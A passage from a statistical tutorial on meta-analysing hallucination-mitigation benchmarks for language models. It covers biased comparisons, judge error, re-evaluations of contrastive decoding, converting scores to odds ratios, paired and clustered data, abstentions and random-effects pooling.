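| Papers | 7 | 8 |
| Effects | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

The manual analysis suggests no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and human writers, while the automated one suggests that language models are somewhat more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the conclusions broadly similar because earlier research on repeated analyses had accepted differences of up to 0.20. That tolerance is larger than either estimate, and it would also count a result of −0.15, which favours human writers, as agreeing with the manual analysis.

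The two analyses had five papers in common. AutoSynthesis missed one of the manual review's other papers in its search and couldn't get the full text of another. It added a paper that came out after the manual search ended, a preprint from a site the manual reviewers hadn't searched, and a paper on people's message preferences that the manual review's lead author judged irrelevant. Its model had instructions to include a paper when in doubt.

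Decisions within papers may have mattered as much. Two papers supplied half of the 20 effects. One contributed three outcomes from each of two experiments, and the other contributed two outcomes for each of two models. The second paper's four effects average about 0.34. If every effect counted equally, removing these four would lower the mean from about 0.14 to about 0.09. Taherinezhad and colleagues removed one result at a time to check whether any single result dominated, and the estimate stayed between 0.13 and 0.16, but this check can't show the influence of a paper with four results.

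AutoSynthesis also appears to have counted three experiments twice. Its list includes two titles by the same first author, each with studies of messages about a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a set of other policies. The software removes duplicates by comparing titles, so it would not have caught them. Removing the copies would barely change the mean, but counting them makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

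Inclusion explains only part of the gap. Across the seven effects that appeared in both analyses, the two sets of values correlated at only 0.69, so the numbers taken from the same papers also differed. Still, the case shows why a protocol has to cover results as well as papers. For benchmarks, it should specify in advance how to handle a paper that reports three prompts, five settings and two graders for the same comparison.

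### Checking for biased comparisons

Medical reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias with a standard list of questions, such as whether doctors could influence which patients got the drug. An analyst can do the same for benchmark papers to find out whether anything other than the mitigation differed between the two runs.

Authors have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. They may try a dozen prompts for the mitigation but run the baseline with the software's default settings. Even the choice of decoding method can change the hallucination rate. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), one small model hallucinated on 36% of questions when it sampled words according to their probabilities, and on 34% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word.

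Authors who try many settings should choose among them using questions that are not in the test set. Suppose a mitigation has no effect, the hallucination rate is 30%, and the authors try ten settings on the same 200 test questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the ten errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be, on average, about five points below the true rate by chance alone. The errors are usually correlated because the settings are tested on the same questions, so the bias would be smaller, but it always favours the mitigation.

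A mitigation and its baseline should also match in compute and prompts. A method that drafts five answers and picks one should be compared with a baseline that also drafts five, perhaps choosing by majority vote. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of how the answer is picked from the benefit of extra attempts. An instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" should appear in both prompts or neither, unless it is the mitigation under test.

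Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, is less of a problem for a comparison than for a leaderboard because it usually affects both the baseline run and the run with the mitigation. It still lowers the baseline's error rate, which leaves fewer errors for the mitigation to fix. It seriously biases the comparison when only one run benefits, as when further training uses data that overlap with the test, or a search tool finds a web page that lists the benchmark's answers.

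The analyst can rate each comparison as low, unclear or high risk on each of these points, then repeat the pooling without the high-risk results. Adding the ratings into one score is a bad idea because several good ratings could hide a fatal flaw.

### When the judge treats the two runs differently

An automated judge can create an effect from nothing if its error rate differs between the runs. Suppose a mitigation makes a model cite sources but doesn't change how often it hallucinates, which is 20% of the time. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the good answers in both runs. It misses 10% of the baseline's hallucinations but 30% of the mitigation's, because the citations make false answers look well supported. With 1,000 answers in each run, the results would be:

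| | Baseline | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hallucinations | 200 | 200 |
| Hallucinations the judge catches | 180 | 140 |
| Good answers it wrongly flags | 40 | 40 |
| Measured hallucination rate | 22% | 18% |

The mitigation falsely appears to remove almost a fifth of the hallucinations. The log odds ratio is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.11, which is statistically significant. Testing more questions would only make the false result look more convincing.

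A judge that is equally inaccurate on both runs does less harm. If it missed 30% of hallucinations in each, both measured rates would be 18% and the comparison would correctly show no effect. The same judge would understate a real effect, though. A mitigation that halved the true rate from 20% to 10% would lower the measured rate from 18% to 11.5%, a reduction of about a third.

The paper should therefore compare the judge with human labels separately for each run, not just report the judge's overall accuracy. The people who label the answers shouldn't know which run an answer came from.

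### Contrastive decoding

Research on contrastive decoding shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Much of this work concerns multimodal models, which take images as well as text and sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. A model gives every candidate for the next word a score. Contrastive decoding calculates the scores twice, once from the real input and once from an input that researchers have degraded to encourage hallucination, and combines them:

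adjusted score = (1 + α) × score from real input − α × score from degraded input

The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is often 1. The idea is that a word that scores well even with degraded input is probably a guess, so the subtraction should lower its score. Three common ways to degrade the input are adding noise to the image (VCD), adding a misleading instruction (ICD), and keeping only the least informative parts of the image (SID).

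All three also discard any word whose probability is below some fraction, typically a tenth, of the most probable word's. This plausibility constraint keeps the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it can also remove wrong answers that the model would otherwise sometimes sample. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a model that must say whether an image contains a cell phone. The model gives the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "Yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers "No". Greedy decoding would also always answer "No", without any contrast.

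Many papers on contrastive decoding used sampling as the baseline, so the constraint could explain their gains. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They had three models describe 500 images and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
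|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On LLaVA, SID appears to reduce hallucination compared with sampling (log odds ratio −0.23), but it shows no benefit compared with greedy decoding (+0.07, slightly worse). With 500 images, the difference from greedy decoding could easily be chance. On the other two models, the constraint alone beat both contrastive methods by several points.

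Pooling can't fix this bias. If 20 papers all compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling, their results may agree closely, and the meta-analysis will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A protocol for this topic should require a greedy baseline or a run with the constraint alone.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar size and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, the noise did better than VCD (51.4% of captions mentioned an absent object, against 57.2%) and about as well as SID (51.5% against 51.8%). They tried this control on only one model, and the caption measure recognises only 80 kinds of object.

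The gains on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, have another explanation. Half the right answers are "Yes", but models often say "No" too much, so a method can raise accuracy just by making them say "Yes" more often. Yin and colleagues found that VCD raised LLaVA's share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% on one set of images, and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where the model already said "Yes" too often, VCD increased that share further, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised a larger LLaVA model's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, more than VCD did, although it helped the smaller model less than VCD.

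In the newer study, Bendre and colleagues added the same constant to the "Yes" score on all 9,000 questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% under greedy decoding to 86.86%, higher than any of the three contrastive methods reached. They chose the constant using the test questions, but tuning one number on 9,000 questions can't produce much of that gain. They also found that VCD pushed 96.5% of the model's false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes".

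The evidence is less one-sided than either paper's conclusions suggest. When Yin and colleagues used sampling, the constraint alone gave 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain in one comparison, but nearly all of the gain in two others. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is unrelated to hallucination, which fits the results for VCD. But the adjustments from ICD and SID distinguished false "Yes" answers from true ones somewhat better than chance, with scores of 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

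More favourable results come from *CONCOR*, a benchmark that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed to test the adjustment without the constraint. A model sees an image and chooses from five objects, some of which are absent. On questions with a single right answer, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 71.1% without contrastive decoding, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD and 81.5% with SID. It was 83.1% with AvisC, a method that neither re-evaluation tested. SID and AvisC improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question format, while VCD did so in none.

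These accuracies come from sampling, however, and contrastive decoding can make sampling more like greedy decoding even without the constraint. Suppose a model gives the right object a 60% chance and a wrong one 40%, but gives them equal chances when the image is degraded. With α at 1, the formula doubles the gap between the scores, and the chance of a right answer rises to 69%. Greedy decoding would choose the right object every time, even without the formula. This may explain some of SID's and AvisC's gains, so their results also need to be compared with greedy decoding. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) makes this comparison for a different decoding method and still reports fewer hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5.

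For text-only models, the best-known relative of these methods is DoLa, which contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that the original DoLa paper had miscalculated its scores. The corrected gain on the first Llama models was much smaller, though still substantial. On most other models the improvements were not statistically significant, even though the researchers chose DoLa's best settings on the test questions, which should have raised its scores. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that better ways of choosing the layers match or exceed DoLa's improvements on several models. But its TruthfulQA results, like those in *Steering off Course*, are multiple-choice scores, so the eligibility rule excludes them from a pool of results on what models write.

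## Converting benchmark scores to a common effect size

Even a set of fair comparisons will include a mixture of percentages, claim counts, ratings and net scores, some based on a few dozen questions and others on thousands. Before pooling the comparisons, the analyst needs an effect size and its standard error from each one.

A recent hospital study makes a good worked example because it gives more detail than most benchmark papers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, check 213 prescriptions for problems such as wrong doses. The model checked each prescription twice, once from memory and once with the relevant parts of the drugs' package inserts in its prompt. Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination when the model contradicted the insert or established clinical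 guidance. They found hallucinations in 42 of the 213 reviews without the inserts and in 10 of the 213 with them. (The inserts were both the mitigation and the main standard for grading, which favours the mitigation.)

### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

The risk difference is the hallucination rate with the mitigation minus the baseline rate. Here it is 4.7% − 19.7%, or −0.150, which means 15 fewer reviews with hallucinations per 100 prescriptions.

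The risk ratio is the rate with the mitigation divided by the baseline rate. Here it is 10/42, or 0.238, so the inserts removed about 76% of the hallucinations.

The odds ratio does the same with odds, the number of responses that contain a hallucination divided by the number that don't. The odds were 42/171 = 0.246 without the inserts and 10/203 = 0.049 with them, so the odds ratio is 0.20. Its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is −1.61. Analysts pool the logarithms of ratios because averaging the ratios directly can mislead. If one mitigation cuts the odds to a quarter and another multiplies them by four, the effects should cancel out, but the average of 0.25 and 4 is 2.125 rather than 1. The logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39, which average to zero.

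An odds ratio of 0.20 means that the odds of hallucination fell by 80%, not that there were 80% fewer hallucinations. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio here because hallucinations were fairly rare, but the two differ more when hallucinations are common. A mitigation that halves a rate from 60% to 30% has a risk ratio of 0.50 but an odds ratio of 0.29. Misreading an odds ratio as a risk ratio always exaggerates the effect. Published reports often make this mistake, according to Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers.

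In the formulas below, x₁ of n₁ responses contain a hallucination with the mitigation, and x₀ of n₀ do without it. The hallucination rates are p₁ = x₁/n₁ and p₀ = x₀/n₀.

| Measure | Effect size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] |
| Log risk ratio | ln(p₁/p₀) | √[1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀] |
| Log odds ratio | ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] | √[1/x₁ + 1/(n₁ − x₁) + 1/x₀ + 1/(n₀ − x₀)] |

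For the prescription study, the standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/10 + 1/203 + 1/42 + 1/171) = 0.37. Nearly three quarters of the sum under the root comes from the 1/10 term, which represents the ten hallucinations with the inserts. A benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore give an imprecise log odds ratio if the model rarely hallucinates on it.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Suppose someone wants to know what the inserts would do for a model with a different baseline rate. The answer depends on which measure stays the same:

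| Baseline rate | 5% | 20% | 60% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk difference (−0.150) | −10% | 5% | 45% | 80% |
| Same risk ratio (0.238) | 1% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| Same odds ratio (0.20) | 1% | 5% | 23% | 79% |

The measures agree at a baseline of 20%, which is close to the study's own. At 5%, the risk difference gives an impossible negative rate. At 95%, the risk ratio predicts that a model that is almost always wrong will become right three times in four. Risk ratios are also capped when a mitigation does harm, since a baseline of 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.67. An odds ratio always gives a rate between 0% and 100%.

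Another drawback of the risk ratio is that its size depends on whether errors or correct answers are counted, and benchmark papers differ in which they report. If a mitigation lowers the share of unfaithful summaries from 4% to 2%, the risk ratio is 0.50 for unfaithful summaries and 1.02 for faithful ones, which looks like almost no effect. The odds ratios are 0.49 and 2.04, and their logarithms differ only in sign.

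A zero count causes problems for all three measures. Suppose a model hallucinates on 6 of 100 questions at baseline and on none with the mitigation. The odds ratio is then zero, which has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each of the four counts, which gives a log odds ratio of −2.63 with a standard error of 1.47. Adding a tenth of a response instead would give −4.17, so the estimate mostly reflects an arbitrary choice. The risk difference is −0.06 and needs no correction, but its standard error is calculated as if the rate with the mitigation were known to be zero. If neither run produced a hallucination, the comparison contains no information about the ratio, and Higgins and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

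The log odds ratio is the best default for hallucination benchmarks, whose baseline error rates range from a few percent to well over half. But mitigations don't necessarily multiply the odds of an error by a constant. If a search tool corrects half of all errors on every benchmark, its risk ratio is always 0.50, while its odds ratio is 0.29 where the baseline is 60% and 0.49 where it is 4%. An analyst could mistake that gap for a real difference in the tool's effect between benchmarks. Repeating the analysis with risk ratios shows whether the conclusions change. *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* (Jackson, Baker and Bowden, 2012) describes a more systematic version of this check, covering a family of measures that includes the odds ratio and the risk difference. On any scale, the pooled result is much easier to use if the analyst converts it back into rates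 for a few baselines, as in the table above.

### Pairing

The formulas so far treat the two runs as if they used different prescriptions, but both used the same 213. Liu and colleagues give the full breakdown:

| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without inserts | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| No hallucination without inserts | 1 | 170 | 171 |
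| Total | 10 | 203 | 213 |

If the two runs were unrelated, about two prescriptions would have hallucinations in both. There were nine, because prescriptions that were hard for the model without the inserts tended to be hard with them too. The correlation between the runs is 0.39. A sample with unusually hard prescriptions would raise both rates, so part of the sampling error cancels out when we compare them.

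To take this into account, the analyst calculates a variance for each run and subtracts a term for the correlation r:

variance = V₀ + V₁ − 2r√(V₀V₁)

Without the inserts, V₀ is 1/42 + 1/171 = 0.030. With them, V₁ is 1/10 + 1/203 = 0.105. Subtracting 0.044 from their sum, 0.135, gives a variance of 0.091 and reduces the standard error from 0.37 to 0.30. James Pustejovsky gave an equivalent formula on a mailing list for meta-analysts, and Viechtbauer (2023) showed in *calculate effect size and variance for prepost proportion data* that his software package metafor produces the same results.

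Pairing improves the precision of all three measures:

| | Estimate | Standard error, ignoring pairing | Standard error, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −0.150 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Log risk ratio | −1.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Log odds ratio | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio narrows from 0.10–0.41 to 0.11–0.36. This would give the study almost 50% more weight in a precision-weighted average.

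Another odds ratio for paired data uses only the prescriptions on which the runs disagreed, and here it is 1/33, or 0.03. metafor's *Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures* calls this the conditional odds ratio and the 0.20 the marginal one. Both are legitimate, but pooling them together would combine different quantities. Most papers give only the two overall rates, which are enough to calculate only the marginal odds ratio, so it is the practical choice.

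Few papers publish a breakdown like this one. Medicine has the same problem with crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 83 such trials of glaucoma treatments and found that many were reported as if the treatments had gone to separate groups of patients.

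The best solution is to get the result for each question from the paper's authors or code repository. Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can then calculate the paired standard error. Without those results, the analyst has to assume a correlation between the paired scores. Zero is the cautious choice because it usually overstates the standard error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) may provide a better guess. It compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same questions. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. When the two scores are similar, this implies a correlation of 0.5. For the prescription study, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 0.027 for the risk difference, close to the true 0.025. But Wang studied tests of accuracy, such as mathematics and coding, and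 compared different models. The correlation could be higher for a small change in decoding and lower for retrieval, which can change an answer completely. An analyst who guesses the correlation should try several values.

Assuming zero everywhere is cautious for each result, but when results are pooled, it reduces the weight of papers that don't report paired results and makes real differences between results look like sampling error.

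### Recovering a missing standard error

Many benchmark papers report no standard errors, but an analyst can usually reconstruct them from the number of items. The invented record in the previous section had 310 wrong answers out of 1,000 without retrieved passages and 240 with them. This gives a log odds ratio of −0.35, with a standard error of 0.10 if the runs are independent and 0.07 if their correlation is 0.5.

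If a paper gives only percentages, the analyst has to reconstruct the counts. Rounding rarely matters for rates near 50%, but can matter a lot for low ones. A rate of "2%" on 1,000 summaries could mean 15 to 24 hallucinations. The log odds at the two ends of that range differ by 0.48, about twice the standard error of the log odds at 2%.

The same arithmetic can reveal a wrong item count. With 213 items, 42 hallucinations give a rate of 19.7% and 43 give 20.2%, so no count gives 19.9%. If a paper reports 19.9%, that figure probably excludes some items or averages several runs.

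When a paper gives a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92. For a ratio, the analyst takes logarithms of both limits first. For an odds ratio of 0.70 with an interval from 0.58 to 0.86, the standard error of the log odds ratio is (ln 0.86 − ln 0.58)/3.92 = 0.10.

An analyst can also calculate the standard error from an exact p-value. The analyst looks up the corresponding z-score, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and divides the effect by it. For a difference of four percentage points with p = 0.03, z is 2.17 and the standard error is 1.8 points. Given only "p < 0.05", the analyst can calculate just an upper limit on the standard error.

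Standard errors derived from p-values are approximate because tests calculate uncertainty in different ways. Liu and colleagues report a test statistic of 28.26 from McNemar's test, which compares the 33 prescriptions with the one. Its square root, 5.32, serves as the z-score. The resulting standard error is correct for the log odds ratio (0.30) but too large for the risk difference (0.028, compared with 0.025 by direct calculation).

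Reported error bars can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones, and a meta-analysis using the reported ones would give those results roughly three to six times the weight they should have relative to results with correct error bars.

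### Several answers to each question

A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain and partly on which answers the model happens to give. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. Some researchers reduce the prediction noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance for n questions with K answers each:

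variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the model's chance of hallucinating varies evenly from 0% on the easiest to 100% on the hardest. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points with one answer per question, 2.4 with five, and 2.0 with unlimited answers. An analyst who treated the five answers to each question as separate items would have 1,000 items and a standard error of 1.6 points, which is below the 2.0-point minimum for 200 questions.

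Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can understate the standard error much more on real data. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, sampled 50 answers to each of the 756 questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0%, with a standard error of 1.0 point. Treating all 37,800 answers as independent would have given a standard error of 0.23 points.

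Averaging helps even more in a paired comparison, where much of the data noise cancels out. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference between two typical models is about six points when each model answers once and the analyst ignores pairing. Pairing lowers it to about four points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to one or two. So when a paper averages many answers, a standard error reconstructed from the item count alone may be several times too large.

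Authors sometimes run a benchmark five times and report the standard deviation of the five scores. This standard deviation measures only prediction noise, because the questions are the same each time. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so running their model again should have given nearly identical answers and a standard deviation close to zero, but the result would still have been different on another 213 prescriptions. When a paper reports the standard deviation of repeated runs, the analyst should ignore it and calculate the standard error from the item count.

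### Many claims in one answer

Benchmarks such as FActScore check every claim in a long answer. The claims in one answer are not independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get a whole series of facts wrong. If each answer contains m claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is ρ, the true variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of about

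1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a model writes 200 biographies with 25 claims each, and a mitigation lowers the share of false claims from 20% to 15%. The log odds ratio is −0.35. Treating the 5,000 claims in each run as independent gives a standard error of 0.053. If ρ, the correlation between claims in the same biography, is 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the standard error is 0.098. The effect is still statistically significant, but each run contains as much information as about 1,500 independent claims. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 and the effect is no longer significant.

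There is little evidence on the correlation between claims, but Miller measured the effect of clustering on benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. If the groups were all the same size, these increases would imply correlations between questions in the same group of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

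*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, resampled whole groups of related comparisons instead of individual ones. This made the confidence intervals 11 to 27% wider but didn't change the ranking of the models.

Questions can also be related in benchmarks with no obvious groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found some clustering of similar questions in every benchmark they checked, including TruthfulQA, where it was fairly mild. On four security tests, they estimate that the usual methods overstate the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These factors are probably too high because their model assumes that all questions in a cluster are equally difficult.

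The simplest way to handle claims is to make the prompt the unit of analysis. The analyst calculates the share of false claims for each prompt in both runs, subtracts one share from the other, and finds the standard error of the mean difference across prompts. This accounts for both the clustering of claims within prompts and the pairing of prompts between runs. Individual claims usually can't be matched between runs because the two answers make different claims. To convert an average share p to log odds, the analyst calculates ln[p/(1 − p)], then divides the standard error of p by p(1 − p) to get the standard error of the log odds.

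An effect on claims still differs from an effect on answers. In the earlier example, each answer has 50 claims, and 2% of all claims are false and scattered at random. A mitigation that halves the share of false claims then has an odds ratio of 0.49 for claims but 0.37 for answers with at least one false claim. Converting one odds ratio into the other requires knowing how the false claims were distributed among answers, which papers rarely report.

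### Ratings and AUROC

Some judges rate each response on a scale, for example from 0 for no unsupported content to 10 for a complete fabrication. The usual effect size is then the standardised mean difference, which is the change in the average rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the average falls from 4.0 to 3.4 and the standard deviation is 2, the standardised mean difference is −0.3. Multiplying by π/√3, or about 1.81, converts this to a log odds ratio of −0.54. The standard error must be multiplied by the same factor.

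This conversion treats a hallucination as any response whose rating passes some cut-off, and assumes that ratings in both runs follow a bell-like curve with the same spread. The assumption may be reasonable for a broad quality score, but it fits faithfulness ratings poorly if most summaries get a perfect score and a few get a terrible one. The result also depends on how varied the questions are. If a mitigation lowers ratings by 0.6 on two benchmarks with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the log odds ratio will be twice as large on the second. It is better to obtain the individual ratings and count how many pass a cut-off that the protocol fixed in advance. If that is impossible, the analyst can pool the converted results separately, or include them with the others and check whether the conclusion depends on them.

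Papers on hallucination detection often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Formulas can convert an AUROC of 0.76 into a standardised difference of about 1.0, and that into a log odds ratio of 1.81. But this log odds ratio measures the difference between the detector's scores for false and true answers, not the difference between a mitigation and a baseline. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.76 whether the model hallucinates 5% or 50% of the time.

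An AUROC for a hallucination detector doesn't belong in a pool of mitigation effects, even if a formula can convert it to the same effect size. A system that uses the detector to block suspicious answers is a mitigation, and the analyst can use its results if the paper reports the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals at a fixed threshold.

### When the model abstains more often

Blocked answers and other abstentions make it less obvious what the denominator should be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without a prompt that encourages it to decline when unsure (the numbers are invented):

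| | Baseline | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 60 | 25 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 60% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 60% | 42% |

The odds ratio for errors is (25/75)/(60/40) = 0.22 among all questions and (25/35)/(60/40) = 0.48 among attempted questions. However, accuracy has fallen from 40% to 35%.

The odds ratio for errors among all questions falls when a model abstains more, even if it abstains at random. A program that deleted 40 of the baseline's answers at random would leave about 24 right and 36 wrong. Its odds ratio among all questions would be 0.38, which looks like a large improvement even though the program can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Among attempted questions, its odds ratio would be 1.

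The figure for attempted questions avoids this problem but has others. The two runs no longer cover the same questions, because the model's abstentions determine which ones are counted, and a model that answered only one easy question, and got it right, would have an error rate of zero. Artificial Analysis instead divides by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. The baseline never abstains, so its hallucination rate by that measure is 100%, and the odds ratio can't be calculated without adding half-counts.

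Analysts should therefore report one effect for wrong answers and one for right answers, counting each as a share of all questions. In this example the odds ratios are 0.22 for wrong answers and 0.81 for right ones. With only 100 questions, chance could easily explain the fall in right answers but not the fall in wrong answers. Together the two rates determine the abstention rate. Because both effects come from the same answers, they aren't independent, and analysts should pool them separately or with a model that accounts for the dependence.

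Whether the prompt is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. It removed 35 wrong answers but also five right ones. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts c points, the prompt helps whenever 35c is greater than 5, or c is greater than about 0.14. Nearly everyone asking about drug doses would accept that trade, but someone brainstorming pub quiz answers might not.

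Papers don't always report all three counts, but two published figures are often enough to work out the third, as with Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score earlier.

The prescription study had no abstentions, but the model could have hallucinated less simply by raising fewer concerns. With the inserts, the number of concerns it raised fell only slightly, from 101 to 94, and the number that were not hallucinations rose from 59 to 84.

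## The random-effects model and results that are not independent

Once every comparison has an effect size and a standard error, the analyst can combine the effect sizes in a weighted average. The right weights and the uncertainty of the average depend on whether the mitigation has the same true effect in every comparison.

### Two models and their weights

In the formulas below, yᵢ is the log odds ratio from comparison i and sᵢ is its standard error. The common-effect model assumes that every comparison estimates one true effect, μ:

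yᵢ = μ + eᵢ

The sampling error eᵢ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation sᵢ. Under this model, a search tool changes the odds of hallucinating by the same factor on trivia as on legal questions, and results differ only because each benchmark has a limited number of items.

The random-effects model gives every comparison its own true effect:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the true effects, and uᵢ is the gap between that mean and the true effect in comparison i. The gaps come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. More test questions would shrink eᵢ but not uᵢ. If τ is zero, the two models are the same.

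Both models weight each result by the inverse of its variance, because this gives the most precise average:

| | Common effect | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight wᵢ | 1/sᵢ² | 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) |
| Pooled mean | Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ | Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ |
| Standard error of the mean | 1/√Σwᵢ | 1/√Σwᵢ |

Under the common-effect model, a result with a standard error of 0.1 has nine times the weight of a result with a standard error of 0.3. If τ is 0.4, the random-effects model gives it only about 1.5 times the weight. A benchmark with 10,000 questions measures the effect very precisely, but only in one setting.

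Statisticians disagree about how to choose between the models. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, suggest testing whether the results differ by more than chance and using random effects if they do. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the medical reviewers' handbook, say that nobody should choose based on such a test. Their advice suits benchmarks better, because the test often misses real differences when there are few results, and a mitigation is unlikely to have an identical effect on every model and task.

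### Five results, worked through

Suppose five papers test retrieval on different kinds of question. The prescription numbers come from the hospital study in the previous section, and the rest are invented.

| Task | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | −1.61 | 0.30 | 5% | 16% |
| Medicine | −0.40 | 0.15 | 18% | 21% |
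| Trivia | −0.10 | 0.10 | 41% | 23% |
| News | +0.05 | 0.12 | 29% | 22% |
| Law | −0.80 | 0.25 | 7% | 18% |

The common-effect weights, 1/sᵢ², add up to 241. The weighted mean is −0.23, with a standard error of 1/√241 = 0.064, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.90. The interval is narrow and excludes the estimates for prescriptions, medicine, news and law. Trivia and news have 70% of the weight, so they pull the mean towards zero.

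Cochran's Q measures how far the results scatter around this mean:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled mean)²

Each term is a result's distance from the mean, measured in standard errors and then squared. If all k results shared one true effect, Q would average about k − 1, which is 4 here. It is 34.8, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in a million. Prescriptions contribute 21.2 of the 34.8.

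The most widely used method of estimating τ², by Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, works backwards from Q. When true effects vary, the expected value of Q is

(k − 1) + τ² × (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

where the weights are still the common-effect ones. DerSimonian and Laird set this equal to the observed Q and solve for τ²:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

If the answer is negative, they set τ² to zero. In the example, τ² = (34.8 − 4)/(241 − 71.3) = 0.18, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Using this value in the weights moves the mean from −0.23 to −0.50, which is an odds ratio of 0.61. If the baseline hallucination rate is 30%, that odds ratio lowers it to about 21%.

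The mean moved because the random-effects model gives more weight to prescriptions and law, the least precise and most favourable results. If small tests look better only because authors publish the ones with lucky results, the random-effects mean will be further from the truth than the common-effect mean. A later section covers tests for this pattern.

### Other estimates of τ²

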